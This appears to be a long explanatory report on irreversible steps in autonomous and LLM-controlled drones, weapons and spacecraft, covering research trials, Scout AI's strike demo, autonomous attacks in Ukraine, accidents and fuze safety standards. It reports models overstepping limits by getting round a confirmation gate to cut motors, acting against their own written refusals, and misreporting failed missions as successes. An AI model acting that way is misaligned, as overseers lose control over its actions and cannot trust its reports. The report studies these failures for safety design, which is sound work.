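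In the main campaign, only Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off completed the confirmation and cut the motors, and it did so in all ten trials. With reasoning switched on, the same model refused all ten times. Outside the main campaign, a model with 235 billion parameters and one with four billion also completed the confirmation and cut the motors, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

The confirmation step stops accidental calls, as intended, but it can't stop an agent that persists, because the server gives the code to the agent itself. Ramos Silva and Burke, who call the step "a round-trip, not a wall", propose sending the second confirmation over a channel that the model cannot write to, but they have not built this. If a drone's bomb rack were controlled as an actuator, releasing a bomb would require the same kind of code, and an agent with the wrong target could get it just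 as easily.

The researchers also cite a test in which a stricter gate for commands to small electronic devices refused all 138 attempts by models to exceed their permissions, but only 78% of the commands that came from injected instructions. The mission calculations assumed a gate that catches 90% of errors. The 78% figure can't replace that assumption because it comes from deliberate attacks on a different kind of machine, but it suggests that checking commands against a list of permissions may let many errors through.

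Fixed limits held in every trial, but they apply only to what a designer can specify in advance, such as a height or a boundary. If the right target and the wrong one are in the same field, a geofence around it would allow the drone to attack either.

### Real flights and the emergency stop

In August 2026, Ramos Silva and Burke tested their system on real quadcopters in an outdoor net cage about six metres in size. On the first flight day, the server limited the aircraft to a height of three metres and a speed of two metres per second, and a safety pilot held a radio transmitter that could override the model. The models passed 25 of 27 scored trials. In the other two, the model gave up, once after the server refused a target and once after the aircraft's state changed between two commands.

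In one task, the model had to roll an imaginary die, fly one metre in the direction it indicated, and land. Models from five companies all completed it on both an ArduPilot and a PX4 aircraft. The researchers summarise this as ten out of ten, but the ten successes took twenty attempts. Counting eventual successes is a reasonable way to show that a task is feasible, and the netting and the low speed limit reduced the harm a failed attempt could do. The same measure would be misleading for a step that can't be undone, where only the first attempt counts.

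During one flight, the operator ordered the ArduPilot aircraft to a point 30 metres outside the permitted area. The server rejected the command, and the aircraft held its position and later landed normally. The error was recoverable because the server checked the destination before the aircraft began moving towards it. A check that acted only after the aircraft had crossed the boundary would have had to stop it in the space that remained.

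The team also tested a stop that works without the model or the server. The safety pilot flips a switch on the transmitter to stop the aircraft's motors. The switch worked on both types of aircraft, which fell from a hover to the floor of the cage. The PX4 aircraft rolled before it settled upright, undamaged.

An emergency stop of this kind can itself be irreversible. A multirotor has no wings to glide on, so it falls when its motors stop. Ignoring air resistance, it would hit the ground at about 28 kilometres per hour from three metres and about 113 from fifty. The drop did no lasting harm in the cage, but a fall from fifty metres would probably destroy the aircraft and could kill someone underneath. If the drone were carrying explosives, the fall could also set them off.

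Other ways of stopping are easier to correct, because a drone ordered to hover or return can receive a different order a moment later. Cutting the motors in flight is justified only when continuing is worse, for example when the drone is flying into the path of an airliner and no longer responds to other commands. Acting and waiting are then both final, as in the earlier case, and the pilot may have only a second or two to decide.

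DroneServer originally did not apply this distinction in its emergency-stop function, which could land the aircraft, return it or cut its motors without confirmation. A separate function for cutting the motors did require confirmation. In one trial of the forged message, GPT-5.2 refused every order in its written reply and then used the emergency stop to cut the motors. The call was probably harmless because the missions started on the ground, but in the air it would have brought the aircraft down. The emergency stop now requires confirmation to cut the motors, but not to land or return, so that the check does not delay a recovery.

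That solution delays an urgent stop if only the model can make it, because the model has to make two calls. In this system the pilot can make urgent stops with a switch, but the pilot was a few metres away and could see the aircraft. An operator many kilometres away would depend on the same radio link and camera as everyone else, and would often not know what the drone was about to fall on.

### Which failures would have been final

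A simulated failure destroys no real aircraft, so it is irreversible only in the sense that a similar real failure would be. The published results allow a partial classification of failures as irreversible or recoverable.

| Failure | Runs | Recoverable or final? |
|---|---|---|
| Ramos Silva and Burke: next command sent before arrival | 20 | Recoverable by flying the leg again, but only if someone notices the false report |
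| Ramos Silva and Burke: server left parts of a route unflown | 16 | Recoverable in the same way |
| Ramos Silva and Burke: model carried out a destructive order | 13 | Cutting the motors is final in the air, and erasing the only copy of a log is final anywhere |
| Ramos Silva and Burke: all other causes | 74 | Mixed; the article leaves their breakdown by cause to a supplement |
| Lim and colleagues: any failed search | 181 | Unclear, because the results combine collisions with harmless failures |
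| Uysal and colleagues: invalid plan, uncertain detection or blocked command | Not given | Recoverable if the program stops before the drone moves |

The group of 74 contains at least one case that began with a reversible command. The model GLM-4.7-flash flew its simulated aircraft to a hospital, then drew a new geofence around the hospital and switched it on. The server then refused every command that would have taken the aircraft home, and the model reported that it had aborted the mission. Setting a geofence counts as a recoverable step in the twenty-step mission because the operator does it before take-off. In flight, the battery drained while the geofence kept the aircraft from returning, and a real drone would soon have been unable to get home. Someone could still have removed the geofence in time, but the model did not.

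In another trial, a model reported that its mission was complete in the same message that gave its position as 1,209 metres from the launch point. Recovery from such an error depends on the remaining charge and on how soon a person reads the message.

The missing detail matters more for Lim and colleagues' system, because three out of four searches failed. A search failed if the drone hit an obstacle, left the permitted area, or did not get within half a metre of its target in the time allowed. The researchers say that some failures came from moves that were slightly too long or too short, which a drone could correct with another move if it had steps left. Collisions might account for almost none of the 181 failures or for most of them, and a designer would draw opposite conclusions in each case. In the real flights, the person on standby could turn a likely collision into a recoverable error,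 but the study does not report how often that happened.

Uysal and colleagues looked for typical failures and did not measure how often they occur. The three they describe all happen at a check, before the drone has done anything irreversible. In their design, the unreported failures mentioned earlier are more dangerous. For example, a drone that failed to climb and did not report it might set off at tree height. Ramos Silva and Burke give a similar reason for adding a function that makes the model wait. Without it, they say, a model will order a take-off and immediately afterwards a flight to a waypoint, and the aircraft will fly into the ground.

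Faulty instrument readings can hide an irreversible error. On the real ArduPilot aircraft, heat from nearby electronics disturbed the pressure sensor that measures height. After take-off, air from the rotors cooled the sensor and changed its reading. The autopilot interpreted the change as a climb and descended to compensate, while the displayed height stayed constant. Neither the model nor the server could have detected the descent, because both relied on the same reading. A second check would have helped only if it had measured height in another way.

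### Scout AI's explosive strike

Some developers have already connected language models to weapons. On 18 February 2026, Scout AI (2026), an American defence company, released a video of its Fury software directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. According to TechSpot, which cites a WIRED interview with the company's chief executive, the demonstration ended when one drone destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

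A commander gave Fury an objective in ordinary language. A model with more than 100 billion parameters turned the objective into a plan and assigned parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. These smaller models sent commands to the software that drove or flew each machine. The ground vehicle went to its waypoint and released the drones, which searched for the truck. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* explains that Fury leaves each vehicle's low-level control software in place. The research systems do the same, but Fury commands several vehicles at once, and one of them carried explosives.

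The accounts differ in how much they emphasize human control. Scout AI says that Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out, and that a human operator stayed in the loop to supervise. Flaherty's *Swarm control* repeats both statements. TechSpot writes that the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention", and Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* calls the demonstration a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". Scout AI's announcement does not mention the explosive charge or who decided to set it off.

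These statements can all be true, since a commander can approve a plan, watch the mission and do nothing further. Safety depends on whether the commander could still have stopped the strike after seeing which vehicle the drone had chosen. "Supervision" might mean that an operator could stop the strike, or only that the operator was watching a screen.

Approval at the start lets the commander check the route, the timing and the description of the target. Nobody can yet check whether the drones have identified the target correctly, because they have not seen it. According to Scout AI, Fury also adjusts the plan as the situation changes, and it redirected the other vehicles once a drone had found the truck. The plan the machines carried out may therefore have differed from the one the commander approved.

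The three-state chain illustrates how quickly the benefit of an early gate fades. Assume that the agent makes an error in 2% of clean steps and repairs a quarter of outstanding errors at each step. Even if the commander's approval removed every error, 6.3% of missions would be contaminated again six steps later. Without approval, the share would level off at 7.4%. The rates and the number of steps are invented, but whatever their values, a gate directly before the strike would not lose its benefit in this way.

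The demonstration had two irreversible effects, the destruction of the truck and the loss of the drone. Because the charge was set to explode on impact, both had the same commitment point, the last moment at which the drone could still have turned away. TechSpot says that seconds after the drones were directed towards the truck, one received "computational clearance" to detonate, which suggests that software, not a person, made the last check. Neither TechSpot nor Scout AI describes a wave-off or says when the charge became live, both of which weapon safety standards address.

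Roughly speaking, a person set the objective and approved a plan, and software then found the truck, directed a drone at it and authorised the detonation. Other weapons already make the final approach to a target automatically, using onboard vision systems that involve no language model. Fury adds a language model that decides, after the human approval and before the final approach, which vehicle goes where and in what order.

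### How much one strike says about error rates

The demonstration shows that such a chain of models can complete a strike, but it gives almost no information about how often the chain would fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95%. A tester would need 149 successes in a row to show that a system fails less than 2% of the time, and 299 to show that it fails less than 1% of the time.

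Even these figures hold only if the tester reports every attempt. A company making a video can repeat the exercise until it works. If a system succeeded one time in five, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Scout AI says the demonstration used real hardware and no scripted control, but its announcement does not give the number of earlier attempts.

The setting also determines which errors can occur. Neither Scout AI nor TechSpot mentions people nearby, an enemy jamming the radio link, or other vehicles that the drones could have mistaken for the truck. If the truck was the only vehicle in the area, the drones could miss it but could not strike the wrong vehicle. Repeating that test a hundred times would help measure how often the drones crash or miss, but not how often they misidentify a target. A useful test would include ambulances and farm vehicles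 that look like the target, and cases in which the right decision is to return without striking.

Scout AI does not claim that Fury is ready for combat. TechSpot reports that the company expects to need at least another year of development, and that its chief technology officer says the software is designed to follow rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably, although he considers military use of AI necessary for the United States to remain competitive. The research trials support his concern. Ramos Silva and Burke needed more than a thousand runs, and records that the models could not alter, to discover that half of all failed missions had been reported as successes. Fury assesses the damage itself at the end of its missions, so a tester would have to check each strike independently before counting it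 as a success.

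## Combat use and accidents of other autonomous vehicles

No language model is reported to have controlled any of the vehicles in the following cases. The cases therefore don't show how often language models err, but they do show how final steps go wrong outside a simulator or a net cage. Two are attacks in the war in Ukraine, and nearly all the evidence about those comes from one side. The rest are accidents that government bodies investigated.

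### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten small quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut and let them attack without further orders. The test became public in June 2026, after Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their radio links, searched for targets with onboard software and struck. The journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a one-off test in which the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered.

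Nobody could watch the attack through the drones' cameras because the links were cut. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that people flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the AI-controlled drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". A camera can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but on an active front line it can't easily show which weapon hit them. The deaths are therefore inferred, and the only named source for them is a drone maker. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

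Nobody has reported an error in this case, but the account shows that any error would have become permanent once the drones cut their links. The operators passed this commitment point before any drone had found a target. If the drones attacked everything they met, their software did not have to tell soldiers from civilians, because people had already made that judgment for the whole area. Until the links were cut, people could have corrected a mistake in that judgment, such as overlooking a family in a cellar. Afterward, only the software could have broken off an attack, and its instructions gave it no reason to do so.

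The piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards could also have inspected it beforehand, with the launch depending on what they found. Because people move, the findings would have started to go out of date as soon as the ten drones took off. A short flight and a time limit on the search would have kept them more accurate.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation of the attack. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who had examined wreckage of that drone and others of the same type, the Molniya.

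| Claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could steer the drones by radio | The wreckage had no antennas for an operator's link, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators |
| Each drone carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer | Wreckage | Ukrainian investigators; reporters photographed the computers in two drones |
| The software could keep to a programmed course | Terrain images in the computer's unencrypted memory | Ukrainian experts |
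| The software could recognise certain kinds of target | The drone's code | Ukrainian experts |
| The software selected the target on 6 July | Inference from all of the above | Ukrainian officials and experts |

The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could have recalled that drone or stopped its attack after launch. They are weaker evidence that its software selected the target, because a drone without a radio can also follow stored images to a point that someone marked before launch. The code shows that the program could select a target, which makes selection by software more likely but does not establish that it happened on this flight.

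The operators reportedly sent the drone to a particular petrol station and let software trained to recognise propane tanks choose the target. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* adds that it hit a wall before reaching the tanks. If these accounts are right, the software picked the kind of target its operators wanted, but the drone failed to navigate to it. A gate that checked only whether the target was a propane tank would have let the attack continue.

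It is unclear whether the crash made the outcome worse, since exploding propane tanks could have killed more people. The earliest decision that endangered people was the choice of a petrol station. Humans made that choice and could have reversed it until launch. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) cites both attacks to argue for a treaty. He writes that the drone exploded near sheltering civilians, and points out that its operators had selected a category of target and not a victim.

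The drone could have turned away until shortly before the crash. If it flew at 25 metres per second and could bank at 45 degrees, its turning circle would have a radius of about 64 metres. To avoid a long wall, it would have to start turning at least 64 metres, or two and a half seconds, before reaching it. If its camera or software detected the wall later than that, it could escape only by climbing.

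Obstacle detection would have kept the drone from hitting obstacles on its route, but it would not have protected the people at the station. That would have required a person or a program to notice them and break off the attack. A radio link would have let a person do so, but Ukrainian forces could have detected or jammed its signal.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia has caused without a human in the loop. More attacks of this kind are likely. Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says that Ukraine is testing software in Crimea that selects its own targets. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

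### An engine that started under tow

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a Californian harbour for a US Navy test. The uncrewed boat's engine started, and the boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. The Navy preliminarily found that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

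Starting the engine was a recoverable error as long as someone could still stop it before the boats met. Accounts differ on how long that was. Jeans, reporting for Reuters, cites four people familiar with the matter who say the boat accelerated suddenly. If the tow line was 20 metres long and the boats closed at five metres per second, the crew would have had four seconds. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the boat was out of human control for three minutes, which could have been long enough for someone to shut the engine down. The Navy's statement does not give a duration.

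The best check would have been to disconnect the engine from its controls before the tow began and keep it disconnected until the tow line was off, since a boat under tow doesn't need its engine. This lockout works whether the unwanted command comes from a person or from faulty software, so the Navy could adopt it without first determining where the command came from. A request for confirmation would have helped only if a person had sent the command by mistake. The Navy halted the training activity and said it was adding safety procedures, but didn't describe them.

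Stopping can be as dangerous as carrying on for a boat in the path of other traffic. In another Navy test a month later, one uncrewed boat stalled, and a second ran into it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault, Reuters reported in August 2025.

### A stored signal on the Mars Polar Lander

NASA's *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* lists engine cut-off during landing as an example of a step that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals. The Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA spacecraft, probably failed at this step on 3 December 1999. It was supposed to descend by parachute, unfold its legs, separate from the parachute and use its engines for the last part of the descent. The software was then supposed to shut down the engines when sensors in the three legs detected contact with the ground.

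Contact with Mars Polar Lander ended as planned about twelve minutes before the expected landing, when the spacecraft turned its antenna away from Earth, and was never regained. A review board appointed by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* that the engines had probably shut down too early (JPL Special Review Board, 2000).

When the legs unfolded, the movement could make a sensor give a brief false signal of contact. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* explains that the software accepted a signal as a landing if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and stored the result. When the software began to act on landing signals, close to the ground, it would have found the stored false signal and cut the engines in mid-air.

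Between those two moments the lander's state was contaminated but easy to repair. The software could have erased the stored signal and read the sensors again, or compared the signal with the height measured by the lander's radar. Either check would have taken a fraction of a second. The commitment point came just before the cut-off, and the software took the final step. No one could have intervened because the lander was out of contact for the whole descent.

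People had several chances to find the fault earlier. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team found that nobody had required the software to clear false signals before using the sensors. Engineers tested the lander's legs before launch, but a design error had left the sensors miswired, so no false signal appeared. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that these sensors were known to give false signals when the legs deployed.

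The last chance to catch the error came in the weeks before the landing. After NASA lost the lander's companion orbiter in September 1999, more than 50 senior engineers looked for ways the landing could fail, and they identified a premature signal from the landing sensors as one of them. They accepted the contractor's description of the software and its testing without checking the program itself, which did not work as described.

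This explanation of the loss is also an inference, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board had "little doubt" about it but could not exclude other causes, such as an unsurvivable landing site or a collision with the parachute. The board also found four potentially serious weaknesses in the propulsion and thermal design. The Independent Assessment Team concluded that if the lander got as far as using its descent engines, they almost certainly shut down too early.

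### Five lost Watchkeepers

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a winged surveillance drone that can land on a runway automatically. By 2019, crashes had destroyed five of the fleet's 54 drones. At least three of those crashes happened after the crew had overridden part of the automation.

In October 2014, a crew landing a Watchkeeper drone at West Wales Airport overrode part of the automatic landing because bad weather was approaching, according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. The drone then dived into the runway from a height of three to five metres. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* reports the official finding that the system had wrongly registered a landing and pitched the aircraft down. The same command would probably have been harmless with the wheels on the ground. The full findings of the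 formal military investigation are in the Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016).

In November 2015, another Watchkeeper twice failed to land safely at Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England. Both failures were recoverable because the aircraft could make another approach. The crew then selected a function called master override, presumably as a remedy, but this led directly to the loss of the aircraft, which dived into the runway at an angle of 35 degrees. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes this sequence, based on the official findings in the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016).

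The Army lost two more aircraft in 2017. One came down north of West Wales Airport in February (Defence Safety Authority, 2019), and *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (Defence Safety Authority, 2019) covers the other. According to Janes, investigators found shortcomings in the flight-control system and in cold-weather operation. The authority's former head criticised the manufacturer and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for making it too complex for its crews. This matters for any plan that relies on the crew to approve or block the aircraft's actions, because people who don't understand an automatic system can't judge well when to overrule it.

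The loss of June 2018 is the clearest example. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* gives the sequence:

1. The aircraft touched down beyond its planned point, and its computer failed to register the landing.
2. Near the end of the runway, the system automatically abandoned the landing, increased engine power and climbed away.
3. At 12 metres above the ground, the pilot cut the engine.
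4. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond the planned landing point, in the vicinity of a school.

The investigators found that the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could then have made another approach. Forces News wrote that this would have happened if the crew had taken control, but the sentence makes sense only if the crew had not, because the pilot took control by cutting the engine. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the investigation after a freedom-of-information request, with some details removed for commercial and diplomatic reasons. The ministry labelled it an "NSI report" in the file name, whereas the four earlier losses had each led to a service inquiry.

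In this accident, the automatic system made a recoverable error and was already recovering from it when the pilot took the final step of cutting the engine. The commitment point was the moment before that step. If the aircraft could glide ten metres for every metre of height, it would come down within about 120 metres, with the runway behind it and almost no time to restart the engine.

A message that a go-around was in progress, or a request to confirm an engine cut during a climb, might have stopped the pilot from cutting the engine, and either would have taken only a second or two. A climbing aircraft gains height and therefore time to correct a mistake, whereas a hovering drone uses up its chances of recovery. But the aircraft also moves away from the airfield while the pilot waits. If the pilot believed it was out of control, he or she had a reason to bring it down early, before it reached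 houses or the school.

In the 2014 accident the system registered a landing that had not happened, and in the 2018 accident it missed one that had. Missing a landing is much less serious for an aircraft that can go around. Suppose that a false landing signal in the air does 100 units of harm, because the aircraft is lost, and a missed landing does 1, because the aircraft has to make another approach. The system should then act as if it has landed only when it is at least 99% sure (100/101).

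The Mars Polar Lander could not abort its landing and try again, and engines left running after touchdown might have tipped it over. Its software therefore had to shut them down quickly, so waiting for a longer touchdown signal would also have been risky. Checking the signal against the radar height would have ruled out a false touchdown high above the ground without delaying the shutdown after a real one.

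### The cases side by side

The table omits the Watchkeeper accidents of 2015 and 2017, whose causes are harder to reduce to a single step.

| Case | Earliest recoverable error | Commitment point | Final step, and who or what took it | Check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut, 2024 | None reported | For the operators, when the drones cut their links | Attack, by onboard software | A survey of the area just before launch |
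| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Choosing a petrol station | For the operators, launch; for the drone, its last chance to turn | Crash and explosion, with onboard software in control | A way to see people at the station and break off |
| Navy boat, 2025 | A command that started the engine | The last moment to stop the engine before the boats met | Capsizing, after a command of unknown origin | An engine lockout during the tow |
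| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Storing a false landing signal | Just before engine cut-off | Engine cut-off, probably by software | A new sensor reading or the radar height |
| Watchkeeper, 2014 | Registering a landing in the air | Just before the aircraft pitched down | Nose-down command, by software | An independent measure of height |
| Watchkeeper, 2018 | Missing a real landing | Just before the engine cut | Engine cut, by the pilot | A warning that a go-around was in progress |

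The delay rule from the theory of waiting distinguishes these cases by the drawbacks of adding a check. On the uncrewed boat and the Mars lander, the right check would have had almost no drawback, so it would have been worth including even if the error was very unlikely. In the 2018 Watchkeeper accident, a check would have used seconds that a pilot facing a real loss of control might have needed. In the two attacks, a check by a person shortly before impact would have required a radio link. The designers had removed that link or let the drones cut it, and an obvious reason to do so is to avoid enemy jamming. A military that wants a person to make the final check therefore has to accept a weapon that an enemy can disrupt more easily.

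Two of the cases also show that a check before an irreversible action has to test the right thing. A perfect target recogniser would not have saved the people in Zaporizhzhia, and the engineers who reviewed the Mars landing examined the contractor's account of the software rather than the software itself.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports can't be used to calculate an error rate unless someone also counts the occasions when nothing went wrong. Five losses in a fleet of 54 mean that 9% of the aircraft crashed, but the loss rate per flight depends on how many flights the fleet made. If it made 2,000 flights, the rate would be 0.25% per flight, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08% to 0.6%. With 20,000 flights, these figures would be one-tenth as large. For the attack drones, even the number of failures is uncertain. If a different drone hit each target, the two soldiers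 and the truck would account for three of the ten drones near Bakhmut. The other seven may have missed, crashed or found nothing.

The Mars Polar Lander is a partial exception, because engineers could repeat the suspect step on the ground. In January 2000, they tested a similar lander intended for 2001, and the landing sensors gave false signals in four of five leg deployments, Spaceflight Now reports. With only five tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Even a 28% rate would have been a reason to stop the mission, and the engineers obtained this estimate without losing another spacecraft.

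It is also hard to judge from accident reports whether people should be able to intervene. Crews tend to intervene when something has already gone wrong, so the fact that at least three of the five Watchkeeper losses followed an intervention by the crew doesn't show that interventions are dangerous. Suppose crews had intervened on 100 of 2,000 flights, and three of those 100 flights crashed, compared with two of the other 1,900. The crash rate would be 3% with an intervention and about 0.1% without one. If 20 of the 100 flights would otherwise have crashed, the interventions saved 17 aircraft, but if only one would have crashed, they caused two additional losses. The accident reports would be the same in both cases.

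To tell these possibilities apart, investigators need records of flights on which an intervention worked. These are less common than records of crashes because a recovered aircraft leaves no wreck and often prompts no inquiry. The AAIB, which investigates civil air accidents in Britain, did report on one such flight. In December 2020, both engines of an uncrewed Tekever AR5 stopped unexpectedly while it was circling before a landing at Lydd, in southern England, probably because of a data error on board. A pilot on the ground, who could see the aircraft, took control and landed it. If the engines had stopped far out of the pilot's sight, the same error might have led to a crash.

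In a war, public information also depends on who has a reason to publish it. A drone maker described the Bakhmut test as a success, and Ukrainian officials showed reporters the Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia. Neither side has much reason to publicise an attack by one of its autonomous drones on its own troops. The physical evidence is selective too, because investigators can learn most from weapons that did not work. Some of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, but a drone that explodes on the wrong target destroys much of the evidence of why it went there.

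## How weapon and flight safety standards handle irreversible steps

Armies have had accidents with explosives for far longer than anyone has had them with autonomous vehicles, and engineers have turned many of the lessons into design standards. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, writes that the deaths of soldiers and civilians led to most of the safety requirements for fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's explosive. The standards therefore show how engineers chose to protect against irreversible mistakes. Fuze standards mostly aim to prevent explosions at the wrong time or place, so they help much less with choosing the right target.

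### Fuzes and conditions that occur only after launch

A fuze has to keep a munition from exploding until it is well away from the people who launched it. Redington, an engineer in the US Army's fuze division, says fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to go off by accident. Second World War fuzes had to detect two independent physical conditions before they armed, or removed the last barrier to an explosion. The current American standard is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), which the US military confirmed was still valid in *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023).

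Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, listed the main changes in the draft revision. At least two safety features must be independent and designed so that a single cause is unlikely to defeat both. The fuze may arm only after it has sensed a sequence of conditions during and after launch. A shell fired from a gun, for example, accelerates violently and starts to spin, and neither happens if a soldier drops the crate. The designer must also isolate the safety features from the munition's other processes. Where that is impossible, any other component that helps to enable the safety features, including software, must also meet the fuze standard.

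*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) describes a fuze design that does not qualify. The fuze would arm after it received a signal that the crew intended to launch, a cable disconnected one second later, and the guidance computer reported that it had measured an acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds. The first two are events that a fault could also produce before launch, and the fuze relies on another computer for the third. A language model in charge of such a munition might be able to arm it by sending the right messages, much as some models obtained DroneServer's confirmation code and used it to cut the motors. The model could not, however, imitate an acceleration that the fuze measured itself.

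The fuze also delays arming until the munition has travelled a safe distance. Suppose a drone hovering at 100 metres drops a bomb whose fragments are dangerous up to 40 metres away. If the fuze arms after three seconds of free fall, the bomb is then 44 metres below the drone and has about a second and a half left to fall. Dropped from 30 metres, the bomb would land unarmed after two and a half seconds. Free fall is also only one condition, and the speed of the air passing the bomb would not count as a second, because speed and acceleration both come from the same fall. *MIL-STD-1901A*, which covers rocket motor ignition, calls for delaying arming as long as operations allow. Zhai and colleagues gave the same advice for an office agent's irreversible steps.

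Redington lists the highest acceptable probabilities of a premature event for munitions that leave a launch tube.

| Period | Fuze arms | Munition explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Nobody could establish a rate of one in a million by testing alone, because that would take about three million trials without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to an accident. If an accident requires two independent features to fail, and each fails one time in a thousand, the probability of an accident is one in a million.

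According to Redington, the Army's review board puts the chance that software fails at around 100% in this calculation, and an engineer can then leave out the program's details if the physical safeguards meet the limit on their own. If a wrong firing command is certain and the physical safeguard fails once in a million times, the risk is still one in a million. The same approach would suit a language model, because nobody knows its error rate on a real mission. Its designer would assume that the model will eventually order a wrong release, and work out what else would have to fail before anyone was harmed.

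A fuze can be extremely safe because some physical conditions occur only after launch, but no physical condition occurs only at the right target, so the choice of target lacks this safeguard. If the drone in the twenty-step mission releases its bomb over a farm vehicle, the fuze will still sense the fall and arm as designed.

### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882

The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), also known as MIL-STD-882E Change 1, is the current edition of a broader American standard that covers hazards of every kind, including those of software. Developers must use it to assess the hazards of artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes, a guide to military procurement. For software, engineers consider how severe the outcome could be and how much control the software has, instead of a failure rate. They can't estimate the reliability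 of software as they do that of hardware, according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a software-testing company.

*MIL-STD-882E* has four levels of severity. The highest, catastrophic, includes any death. The standard combines these levels with five categories of control to give an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work. The table gives the index for catastrophic outcomes, with examples from the twenty-step mission.

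| Category | What the software does | Index | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | The agent releases an unguided bomb |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | The agent orders a release, and a separate device can block it |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The agent proposes a release, and a person checks independent evidence before carrying it out |
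| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on it | 3 | The agent supplies background about the area |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in safety | 5 | The agent files the photographs afterwards |

The release at step 17 belongs in category 1 if the agent gives the order itself, because nobody can recall the bomb. Adding a device that can block the order moves the step into category 2, but the index stays at 1 if the outcome would be catastrophic. The index falls to 2 only when the agent needs someone or something else to complete the release.

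An index of 1 requires developers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test its safety in depth. A language model has code, but its behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, which no reviewer can read as instructions. Its developers could do the testing but not, in any ordinary sense, the analysis. The standard would then require them to report the unfinished analysis as a high risk, and an official with the authority to accept such a risk would decide whether to do so.

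The index does not treat irreversibility as a separate factor. Flying beyond the return range and landing are also irreversible, but if the drone is cheap and nobody is underneath, the severity is negligible and the index is 4 even with full autonomy. Selecting the target at step 13 is reversible, but it should get the same index as the release if nothing later checks the choice. A designer who classified the steps only by reversibility would focus on the wrong ones.

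### Rockets that destroy themselves

Autonomous flight termination is the main counterexample to the view that a machine should never take an irreversible step alone. A rocket that leaves its course can fall on a town, so American test ranges require a system that can end the flight, for example by breaking up the rocket or shutting down its engines. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires termination to be irrevocable once it has begun.

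Safety officers on the ground used to decide whether to destroy a rocket. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* explains that an officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, after allowing for the time to send the command. An officer this rushed could destroy a rocket needlessly. The article adds that from 2025, rockets launching from federal ranges would have to carry a unit that makes the decision on board.

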